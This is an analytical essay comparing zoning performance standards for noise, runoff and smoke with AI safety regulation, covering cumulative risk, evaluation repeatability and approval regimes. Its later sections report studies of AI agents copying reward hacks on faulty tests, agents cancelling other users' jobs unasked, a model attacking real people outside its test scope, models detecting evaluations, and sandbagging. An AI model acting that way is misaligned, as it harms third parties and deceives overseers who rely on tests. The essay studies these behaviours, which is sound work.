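Eight homes on one acre produce 39,600 cubic feet of runoff a year, while eight homes on an acre each produce 149,600. Spread-out homes need more road per home, and construction machinery packs the soil so hard that lawns shed almost as much water as pavement. But an official who reviews one acre at a time sees only that runoff from the acre doubles when a builder proposes eight homes instead of one. A site limit of 20 percent hard surface would allow only the lowest of the three densities, which is the one that takes the watershed over 10 percent, unless the builder left open land on the same site, as Bucks County's method encourages.

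The comparison assumes that the remaining land stays undeveloped. If builders filled the whole watershed at eight homes per acre, the runoff would be 396 million cubic feet, more than twice the low-density figure. Richards replies that the watershed would then house 80,000 households, and that at one home per acre the same households would fill eight watersheds and produce almost 1.5 billion cubic feet. This is a good answer for the region, but the stream in the fully built watershed still receives 396 million cubic feet. Higher density protects a particular stream only if something also limits how much of its watershed people build on.

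The model counts only runoff from developed land and uses it as a proxy for pollution. Jacob and Lopez (2009), in *Is Denser Greener?*, used a different model that estimated phosphorus, nitrogen and suspended solids directly, and found the same pattern. As density rose, all three pollutants increased per acre but fell markedly per person.

### How planners limit the total

Planners can instead set the limit on the receiving environment, meaning the stream or the bedroom. The American Planning Association's 1955 review includes an early version from Parsippany-Troy Hills, which capped industrial effluent at 10 percent of a stream's minimum daily flow. This linked the limit to what the stream could absorb. But if the cap applied to each plant separately, ten plants together could discharge as much as the stream carried on its driest day.

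The New South Wales policy adjusts each plant's limit for the number of plants. Its target for a suburban home at night is 40 A-weighted decibels from all industry combined. A new plant normally gets 5 decibels less, or 35, on the assumption that no more than three or four plants affect any home. Three plants at 35 add up to just under 40, and four to 41. When a developer proposes a whole cluster, the policy divides the allowance by the number of plants. Ten new plants would get 40 − 5 − 10 log₁₀(10) = 25 decibels each. That is quieter than the 30 decibels used in the policy as the minimum background at night, so an inspector at the house could hardly measure it. The inspector would have to take readings closer to the machines and calculate the level at the house from them.

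Germany's *Sixth General Administrative Provision to the Federal Immission Control Act* (1998, English text from the Umweltbundesamt) bases a plant's license on the total noise at the worst-affected point. The review must therefore establish how much noise other plants already make, unless the new plant will be at least 6 decibels below the limit. The authority generally can't refuse a plant that quiet, even if noise from other plants already exceeds the limit. A plant exactly 6 decibels below the limit raises a total that is already at the limit by only 1 decibel. But four such plants use up the whole limit by themselves and eight exceed it by 3 decibels, so the exemption brings back the problem that limiting the total was supposed to solve.

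Reviewing each plant as it applies also favors whoever applies first, which German planners call the greyhound principle. *Geräuschkontingentierung* (2006), a standard from the German standards institute DIN, prevents this with a shared noise budget. The municipality decides how much noise the nearby homes may receive, subtracts what existing and planned plants elsewhere will contribute, and divides the remainder among the plots in the new district. A plant can borrow another plot's share, but then the authorities must make sure that nobody else uses it. The standard exempts only contributions at least 15 decibels below the limit, and it would take about 32 contributions at that level to reach the limit. Chicago's dust limits per acre were a simpler budget of the same kind.

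New South Wales also allows a group of neighboring sites to operate as one. Under the Port Authority of NSW's *Landside Noise Guideline* (2020), for example, all the tenants of a port share a single noise goal. A newcomer that has taken the usual measures can pay to quiet a neighbor's machine instead of its own. Such a group needs a noise model, someone to run it, someone to record the trades, and an arrangement that binds every member.

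These remedies require different information. A limit at the receiving point requires a way to separate industrial noise from other noise. A budget requires a list of all sources, including future ones. Case-by-case review requires information only about existing sources nearby, but someone has to repeat it for every application. If several German plants together cause harm, the authority also has to decide which must act, based on what would work, what it would cost, how much each plant contributes and who is at fault.

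Even a limit on the total covers only the sources the rule counts. The New South Wales policy excludes vehicles on public roads, the source O'Harrow's neighbors complained about most. The limit can also be too high. Umweltbundesamt's *Minderung des Gewerbelärms in Städten* (2022), a study of commercial noise in German cities, found health effects from noise below the official limits for dense urban districts.

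### Twenty systems at half a percent

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that each pass a safety test. Suppose 20 systems each have a 0.5 percent chance of causing serious harm in a year, which a regulator considers acceptable for any one of them. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. For 100 systems, it is about 39 percent. To keep the combined chance for 20 systems at 0.5 percent, the regulator could allow each one only about 0.025 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure such a probability for a real model.

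Independence is also a doubtful assumption. Suppose all 20 systems are copies of one model, and a single flaw would make them all fail at once. The chance of any harm is then only 0.5 percent a year, but any harm would involve 20 failures. The average number of failures is 0.1 a year whether the systems fail independently or together, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss the difference. One system's failure can also make the others more likely to fail, in which case the 0.5 percent measured on a system by itself is too low.

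An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how much shared inputs can matter. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between services. In some groups, every agent received the same number in its input, and in others each agent received a different one. Both arrangements used the same set of numbers. With two of the models, agents chose each service about as often in one arrangement as in the other, yet the groups' results differed markedly. Testing how often a single agent chooses each service would not have predicted this difference.

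### Separate agents for separate users

A group can also do badly when each of its members could do the task well alone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied people who shared a resource, such as a budget or a calendar, across 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models. In some runs each person had a separate AI agent, and in others a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. The researchers chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that any difference would come from coordination.

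The coordinator did better in all four settings. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64 percent, while separate agents scored 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they could not. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen.

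Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference. A run can therefore have a good total score even when some users' own agents served them badly, just as a port can meet its shared noise goal while one street gets most of the noise.

In another setting, agents had to fit urgent patients into a fully booked clinic by moving routine appointments. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, separate agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 57 percent of cases and the coordinator in 93 percent. When it arrived in one call, the separate agents succeeded in 93 percent and the coordinator in 97 percent. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents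 did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request, but often placed the order before reading it.

Better organization closed much of the gap. In the computing setting, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead agent that ranked the jobs by value. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator. The lead does much the same job as the manager of a shared noise budget, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents belonging to different people can't be counted on to have a lead when they run into each other. The losses were also unfinished jobs and missed appointments in simulations, so the study shows how groups fail but not how often they would cause serious harm.

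### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy each other's cheating, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but its instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated when they worked alone, 94 percent when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 4 percent when they saw only honest work.

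If 16 agents cheated independently at the 7 percent rate, the team would average about one cheat, and the chance of at least one would be 69 percent. If the system accepted that cheat and the other 15 agents saw it, about 14 would copy it, based on the copying rate Vaid found. An accurate test of a single agent can therefore still be a very poor guide to the team's behavior.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat in the team's records cheated anyway. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the work of six neighbors, but no label showed whether the system had accepted it. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share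 of cheaters reached only 12 percent.

But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of the experiments, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use. Still, they give evaluators a reason to test agents in groups, with access to each other's graded work.

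### Whether anyone could limit the total for AI

A noise budget needs a place to measure, a common unit, a list of sources and someone in charge. AI as a whole has none of these. Models run in many countries, people run downloaded copies in private, and no instrument can measure the probability of a catastrophe.

A narrower limit is more realistic where a shared resource already has an operator. A clinic or a code repository could count the agents that use it, cap their combined requests and set rules for them. Paliskara and colleagues tested one such rule, which stopped an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages. When they reran the failed Opus 5 group orders, 73 percent succeeded with the rule and 46 percent without it. Extending this idea to AI regulation is an inference from a small set of simulations, but it would place the limit with an operator who can see all the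 sources.

Usage data could help with harms that are individually small. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations a day produce about ten cases. If use grows tenfold, the same model produces about a hundred cases a day without crossing any threshold. The European Commission can already consider the number of users when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. Usage data would also show how much depends on a single system. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Anthropic's Claude Code will write more than 20 percent of public code contributions on GitHub by the end of 2026, so one flaw in it could appear in many programs. But the companies hold these data, and the number of conversations is useful only with a reliable error rate.

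Incident reports are closer to a reading at the receiving point, because they count harm that has already happened. They would work best for common, recognizable harms such as fraud. But the reporting duties in the new state laws concern serious incidents, and accumulated harm may consist entirely of cases too small to report. An increase in reports could also mean that people have become better at noticing AI's part in an incident.

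Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that the thresholds address single catastrophes, for which the total harm from many sources matters less. California's SB 53 likewise counts deaths and damage from a single incident, so a thousand separate accidents with one death each would not meet its definition of catastrophic risk. Someone who wants to build a weapon also needs help from only one model. If 20 models offer the same help, the twentieth adds little danger, and the risk depends mostly on the model with the weakest safeguards. A limit on every model suits this problem, provided it also binds the least careful developer.

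The reply is less convincing for accidents and for systems that act against their users' intentions, because every run is another chance for something to go wrong. The American aviation limit that Ziosi and colleagues cite accounts for this by allowing at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. At that rate, the expected number of such failures for a fleet flying 100 million hours a year is 0.1, and it doubles if the fleet flies twice as much. Capability thresholds contain no rate per use, so a model can stay below a threshold even if people run it a hundred times as often.

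## Whether the measurement can be repeated and trusted

A city that fines a factory for a reading of 63 decibels should expect the owner to dispute the reading. The reading is good evidence if a second inspector, using another meter of the same kind, would have got about the same number. To get repeatable readings, inspectors need a meter built to a published standard, a way to calibrate it and a fixed method of measuring. They also need to know how much two properly taken readings can differ, because a reading 3 decibels over the limit proves little if the difference between meters can be 4.

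### The meter and the nose

Chicago's 1955 proposal required a sound-level meter and octave-band filter made to the standards of the American Standards Association. The American Planning Association thought Clarkstown's ordinance specified the instrument best. To calibrate a meter, an inspector fits the microphone with a small device that produces a known sound pressure and adjusts the meter until it shows the matching decibel level. The pressure is often 1 pascal, which corresponds to 94 decibels. Southfield Township required a similar check for smoke readings. Inspectors could use an optical device called an umbrascope instead of the Ringelmann chart, but only if they correlated its readings with the chart.

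Odor was different because nobody had a simple and accurate way to measure it. The proposed ordinance for Rye defined a noxious concentration as the point at which someone could measure the threshold of smell, and called for the result in ounces per thousand cubic feet of air. But it gave the inspector no instrument for measuring this, and the published odor thresholds disagreed widely. Proper equipment could detect toxic gases, but it was difficult to measure the amount reliably.

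By this standard, which is an inference from zoning, an AI evaluation is easier to repeat than judging an odor by smell, because the questions stay the same and a computer can often score the answers. However, evaluators lack a calibrator, a model of known danger they could use to check that a test gives the right result. The closest substitute is a trial with human novices, like the one in a biology laboratory, but such trials are too slow to repeat for every release.

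### Wording, order and repetition

Even a fixed set of questions can produce different results. *Measured or Real* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 models answered 2,365 easy science questions under 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. A single configuration was an unreliable guide to which questions were hard for a model. On a scale where 1 is perfect repeatability, its reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised the figure to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. A total score over thousands of questions should vary less, but an evaluator who uses one wording and one order still has only one measurement.

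A model that scores high is not necessarily reliable. *SO-Arena* (2026) ranks 18 models by performance and separately by reliability, which includes whether a model keeps its answer when only the order of the options changes. The two most reliable models came sixth and eighth in performance.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes consistency in the score. Its 544 prompts are easy for people, such as one that asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly on 18 models. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try and reached 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap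 between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Random error alone explains some of that drop. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed question for the exam only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are weak evidence about simple questions in general.

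The exam shows that one model can have three defensible scores, so a threshold has to specify which one counts. Kelly and colleagues complain that benchmarks usually measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. The ceiling is the right measure for a dangerous capability, because a person who wants to build a weapon can ask again after a bad answer, although a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one gains less from doing so. The floor matters more for a safeguard that is supposed to block every dangerous request.

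### What brings an ability out

Elicitation can change a score much more than the order of the options does. *AlienBench* (2026) rates the structural novelty of models' writing from 0 to 10 under six kinds of prompt. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-6 Luna, averaged 3.28 across the six, but every model scored at least 8.68 under the prompt that primed models to depart from the familiar. Luna's other five scores must therefore have averaged no more than (6 × 3.28 − 8.68) ÷ 5 = 2.2. An evaluator who used only those five prompts would have greatly underestimated the model's ability. Novelty isn't a dangerous capability, but nothing suggests that measurements of dangerous capabilities are less sensitive to prompting. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that what frontier systems can do depends on context, prompting and the tools connected to them.

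Spending matters too, partly because it buys more attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. An evaluator who can pay for only one try would therefore probably miss a capability that an attacker who can pay for twenty would probably find. Money can also buy longer reasoning on each try, but in *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a small budget with a fixed adjustment like the 5 decibels Clarkstown used for hammering.

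Smoke rules specified the gas temperature and the excess air at which an inspector should measure dust. A comparable rule for AI would specify the prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget, or at least require the evaluator to record them. Without those details, a second evaluator cannot repeat the measurement.

If a model completes a dangerous task in a capability test, it has the ability. If it fails, even in a careful test, the evaluator learns only that the prompts and budget used did not bring the ability out, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. This is a problem for a developer that wants to show its model is below a threshold, because it has to rely on failures.

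Chance can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts will fail 30 times in a row about 4 percent of the time. Thirty straight failures are therefore barely compatible with a true success rate of 10 percent, even without considering whether a better prompt would have helped.

### Tests that wear out

A sound meter works as well on the hundredth factory as on the first, but a written test becomes less useful as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this with a simple formula in which a score is the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias, and random noise. The noise term is divided by the test's validity, so halving the validity doubles the noise. Each question adds most to the validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, because questions that every model or no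 model can answer do not distinguish between models.

Saturation is the loss of information at the top of a scale. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and others (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models now score above 90 percent on popular benchmarks. *FrontierMat* (2026) gives an example from materials science. Two Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 percent on an older test but were 18.7 points apart on the harder FrontierMat questions. The Ringelmann chart has the same defect. Its fifth card is solid black, so smoke that thickens beyond that point still reads No. 5.

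Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data and the model remembers answers it could not have worked out. Esposito and Zhang say this lowers a question's value even when its difficulty is right. The effect depends on the kind of test. If a model has memorized the answers to a biology test, its score is too high, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If a model has instead learned which requests appear in a test of its refusals, it will look safer than it is.

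Test developers usually keep questions secret so that models can't memorize the answers. Texas A&M (2026) reports that the team behind Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, published some questions but hid most of them for this reason. Secrecy makes a result harder to reproduce, however, because outsiders can't rerun hidden questions. Esposito and Zhang would keep a changing pool of questions private and publish the procedures, under independent governance. They also expect companies to invest too little in this, because good questions need scarce experts and most of the benefit goes to other people. By contrast, a city can publish its noise limit, the measurement method and the make of the meter without affecting the next reading.

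### A result on both sides of the line

Even a good test can give different results by chance. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. The test allowed internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

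Imagine a rule that prohibits the release of a model if it does this in more than 25 percent of runs. The limit is invented, and far too lenient for real use, but it allows a simple calculation:

- Measured rate: 9 ÷ 43 = 20.9 percent.
- Standard error: √(0.209 × 0.791 ÷ 43) = 6.2 percentage points.
- 95 percent interval: 20.9 ± (1.96 × 6.2), or about 9 to 33 percent.

The measured rate is below the limit, but the interval extends well above it. (The formula is rough for so few runs, but a better one gives 11 to 35 percent, which has the same problem.) The model passes if the regulator has to prove a violation, but fails if the developer has to rule one out. OpenAI took the second approach when it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A rule that sets a limit also needs to say who bears this uncertainty.

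More runs would reduce the margin of error, but slowly. The institute would have needed about 400 runs instead of 43 to bring it down to 4 points. With only five runs, an evaluator would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, assuming a true rate of 20.9 percent.

The interval also covers only the variation between repeated attempts at one challenge. A regulator could not infer from it how the model behaves in a different challenge, just as ten noise readings at the front gate show little about the noise at the back.

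### Engines that passed

All these problems would exist even if the thing under test behaved normally during measurement. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case in which it did not. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes how the cars' onboard computers apparently detected laboratory test equipment. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. American law already prohibited such "defeat devices", but the company evaded the standard for seven years. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that a judgment of $14.7 billion followed.

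The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had faced a similar problem with truck engines. Its laboratory test measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged them. The engines met the limit in the test, but after a period on the road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make the engine more responsive, which increased pollution. The agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest enforcement settlement.

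The manufacturers denied that they had installed defeat devices. The Independent Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, argues that the EPA had approved the electronic controls and that the engines met the agency's standards on its own test. If that is right, the test was a poor sample of driving, and the manufacturers had simply built engines for the test they were given.

In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese distinguishes fraud and gaming, in which a firm uses its freedom to evade the rule, from "teaching to the test", in which it satisfies the letter of the rule at the expense of its purpose. A firm can also do harm while complying in good faith. Early American airbags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, and then killed some children and smaller adults. Regulators then added dummies of other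 sizes.

Coglianese (2017) warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance standards can work badly where officials cannot define, measure or monitor performance, though he doesn't reject such standards. All three tasks are currently difficult with frontier AI.

### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to program a car to recognize when it was being tested in a laboratory, but a language model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in 12 models. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The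 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

This measurement has its own repeatability problems. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another, and a fixed set of questions understated the ability by up to 0.08. Every model rated the real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural, and the writer's identity explained about 11 percent of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues correct for both effects, but an earlier study that did not correct for them could have ranked the models in the wrong order.

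They also asked the models directly, so the study shows that models can tell tests from real use, but it doesn't show how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that whether a model detects a test can be partly independent of whether it changes its behavior as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from eight experiments on 37 open models, and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

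*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

The most worrying possibility for capability thresholds is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The lower bound from a failed test could then be far below the model's real ability. Li and colleagues list sandbagging as a threat to capability tests, along with models that use their knowledge of a test to cheat. Clean results need similar care, since UK AISI found no sabotage of research in three Anthropic models but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success.

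### The replay of the July incident

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted in July as simulated characters. If it really believed this, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published by UK AISI in October 2026. They resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was live. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

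With about four insertions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly, when the researchers asked it separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 insertions, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers note that such an instruction would normally be in the user's or developer's prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

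An evaluator who only questioned Mythos 5 would therefore have been wrongly reassured. The study is also good evidence that the model did not attack merely because it lacked information. Järviniemi and colleagues infer a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They call their evidence about what caused this in training relatively indirect.

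They then tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rate was 8 percent for Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never made the attempt.

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models may reflect progress in alignment, but those models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than better detection of tests.

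Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's were mainly practical barriers, so GPT-5.5 might attack where that is easier. Opus 4.8 often reached its token limit before it finished, so longer runs might have raised its rate.

Awareness can also inflate a result. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more readily than it would in deployment, so its 32 percent could be too high. The attacks still violated its instructions, however, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The events of July support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 said much the same about people who were real.

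The study covers only simulated cybersecurity challenges and relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they actually reached their decisions. It does not measure how often any of these models would attack someone in ordinary use, or show that the newer ones behaved well only because they suspected a test.

### Measuring in use

Regulators discovered Volkswagen's deception only after a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagen cars on the road. Zoning drafters had considered how to measure plants in operation sixty years earlier. In Parsippany-Troy Hills, the board could require a plant to install and maintain continuous recording instruments, so that officials did not have to rely on what they saw during a visit.

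AI developers can make a similar comparison. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer counted how often its model mentioned being tested, both in safety evaluations and in real traffic. Apart from one evaluation of attempts to break the model's safeguards, the rates were similar, which suggests that the tests did not look unusually artificial to the model. The report adds that a model may know it is being tested without saying so. Monitoring in use can also fail for the same reason as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would likely have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a separate incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

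An unannounced test is harder to arrange for a model than for a factory. An inspector can measure a factory's noise from down the street, but a model reads everything the evaluator gives it. Evaluators can instead make the test look like ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes the institute's test runs, which none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Evaluators have to repeat this work for each generation of models, because newer models are better at telling the difference.

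Making a test realistic also conflicts with containing the model. The most realistic way to test a model online is to connect it to the actual internet, as the institute did in July. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. An emissions tester can drive a car on a public road because one trip adds very little pollution, but a single test of a dangerous model on the internet might do significant harm.

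Safety margins work when people know how large the measurement error could be. If a meter can be wrong by 2 decibels, a factory that has to stay within 60 can aim for 58. For an AI test, evaluators can calculate the error due to chance, such as the 12 points on either side in the example above, but they have no comparable figure for weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance. The fourfold jump in *AlienBench* suggests that a margin large enough to cover all untried prompts would put many harmless models over the line. A modest margin is still better than none, because it covers the errors that evaluators can calculate. It also makes a developer act before the best estimate reaches the limit, which would be useful for a hazard that nobody wants to measure by letting it happen.

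Independent testers are the most direct remedy both fields have used. When the planner Ladislas Segoe drafted an ordinance for Kettering, Ohio, he found nearby industrial research firms that could make the measurements at the applicant's expense. For AI, one good tester could do a great deal, because copies of a model are exactly identical, unlike any two cars. The tester would still depend on the developer for access to the version that people use.

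The July incident has had more independent scrutiny than most AI evaluations. UK AISI and Anthropic each analyzed it and shared their findings, and UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a third review. But all three are working from the same set of runs, so they are examining one measurement rather than taking a new one, as a second inspector would by returning to the factory with another meter.

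## Approval, inspection and penalties

In 1953 the New Jersey township of Parsippany-Troy Hills made manufacturers prove in advance that their plants would comply with its limits. The American Society of Planning Officials reprinted the ordinance two years later. A company could not get a building permit in an industrial zone without a certificate of occupancy, and the board of adjustment had to approve every certificate. The applicant submitted plans of the site and everything within 200 feet of it, a description of the operations and their likely effects, engineering plans for controlling those effects, and the number of shifts and workers. The board could ask for more evidence or for changes to the plant. If it did not decide within 30 days, the inspector had to issue the certificate.

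Planners had reason to settle the matter early, since building smoke controls into a new plant costs much less than adding them later.

### Experts and hearings

Chicago already had a smoke abatement department whose inspectors could handle the city's complicated dust measurements. Smaller places needed outside help. Kettering, with 28,000 people, planned to rely on research firms at the applicant's expense. In Clarkstown, the board of appeals would send an application to consultants if it had reasonable doubt about the plant. The town board chose the consultants, the applicant paid them, and they had 30 days to report. A successful applicant got a conditional permit, because the finished plant also had to meet the standards in operation.

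After a Clarkstown plant opened, the burden of proof moved to the town. The building inspector needed reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and the board had to hold a public hearing before finding one. The town paid for any experts it hired to investigate unless a violation was proven, in which case the violator paid.

Parsippany-Troy Hills also kept a list of industries with a reputation for unpleasant effects, such as soap making, petroleum refining and slaughterhouses. The board had to hold a public hearing on each application from these industries. The township chose this over a ban because a new plant might be much cleaner than an old one elsewhere. The American Society of Planning Officials saw two purposes in the hearings. People who feared an industry could hear evidence that it had cleaned up its operations, and companies that had not done so would probably stay away. The hearings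 dealt with the effect that O'Harrow called psychological and could not measure.

Developers do not need a certificate to release a frontier model. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and neither New York's RAISE Act nor the EU's AI Act makes it wait for an official's approval. Outside evaluators examine some models before release. *Updates*, a list of the nonprofit METR's work, includes pre-deployment evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with summaries from June and September 2026. But these evaluations depend on the developer's cooperation, and the evaluator cannot block a release. Developers also do not have to face a public hearing. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the U.S. Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face break-in, but not until September, two months after it happened.

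### Limits that survive in court

In 1976 the mayor of Westover, West Virginia, gave DeCoals a permit to build a coal tipple, a structure for loading coal, on riverside land zoned for industry. The Army Corps of Engineers, two state agencies and the city across the river had already issued permits. Residents of a nearby neighborhood appealed, and the zoning board voted three to two to rescind the mayor's permit. The board expected the tipple to violate two performance standards, which prohibited any dust from leaving the property and limited noise at the property line to 70 decibels.

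The state's highest court upheld the board in *DeCoals, Inc. v. Board of Zoning Appeals of City of Westover* (1981). The justices thought the disputed evidence could have supported either decision, so they left the board's decision in place. They also held that the town did not have to consider whether compliance was technically feasible or affordable. Chief Justice Harshbarger, who wrote the opinion, said in a footnote that he had "serious reservations" about a ban on all dust, but the court left that choice to the town.

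Westover's noise rule probably derives from Warren Township's 1952 ordinance, since the wording is almost identical, down to the misspelling "intermittance". The planners' 1955 review had called this kind of rule meaningless under strict interpretation, because it gives one decibel figure without octave bands or frequency weighting. The justices accepted the figure without discussing that problem.

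An ordinance without numbers did worse in *Beaver v. Borough of Johnsonburg* (1976). James Beaver and his fellow plaintiffs, who lived across the highway from a paper mill's woodchipper in Pennsylvania, sued the mill and local officials over the borough's failure to enforce its ban on "noxious or injurious" noise, dust and vibration. The federal judge dismissed the case. He found that the mill could never know when it was violating the ordinance, and that the zoning board had no criteria for granting or enforcing the mill's permit. The accused officials, who had taken office in 1972 or later, could not know what standards their predecessors had applied in 1966, because the ordinance contained none.

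A numerical limit might not have helped Beaver. A state employee had measured the chipper and found it no louder than the highway and the railroad. The house also stood in the industrial zone, and the mill was much older than the ordinance.

Judges do not always require zoning rules to set numerical limits. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2009) started from a strong presumption that a zoning rule is valid, even one that prohibited "obnoxious or offensive" uses in general terms. It quoted the state supreme court's view that vagueness is usually an argument for criminal cases, since any zoning rule already warns owners that the law regulates their land.

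These cases suggest a problem for AI law, though this is an inference. SB 53 allows the state to fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework. A judge might therefore have to apply the developer's own wording and decide whether a model can "significantly help" someone build a weapon. The developer would struggle to argue that its own phrase was too vague to understand, but the vagueness would also make it hard for the state to prove a violation. A company that wants to avoid fines thus has a reason to keep its thresholds vague. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact than most, and outsiders have already disputed how the company applied it.

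### Anthropic's forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the U.S. securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The company based the declaration on its forecasts and overall rate of progress, not on effects it had observed from current models.

Counting expected effects makes sense for a hazard, because a developer that waited until it had measured a sustained doubling in the pace of progress would take extra precautions only after progress had sped up. The Westover board also acted on a forecast when it stopped the tipple, but the board was independent of DeCoals. Anthropic made its own forecast and wrote the policy that determines what follows from it.

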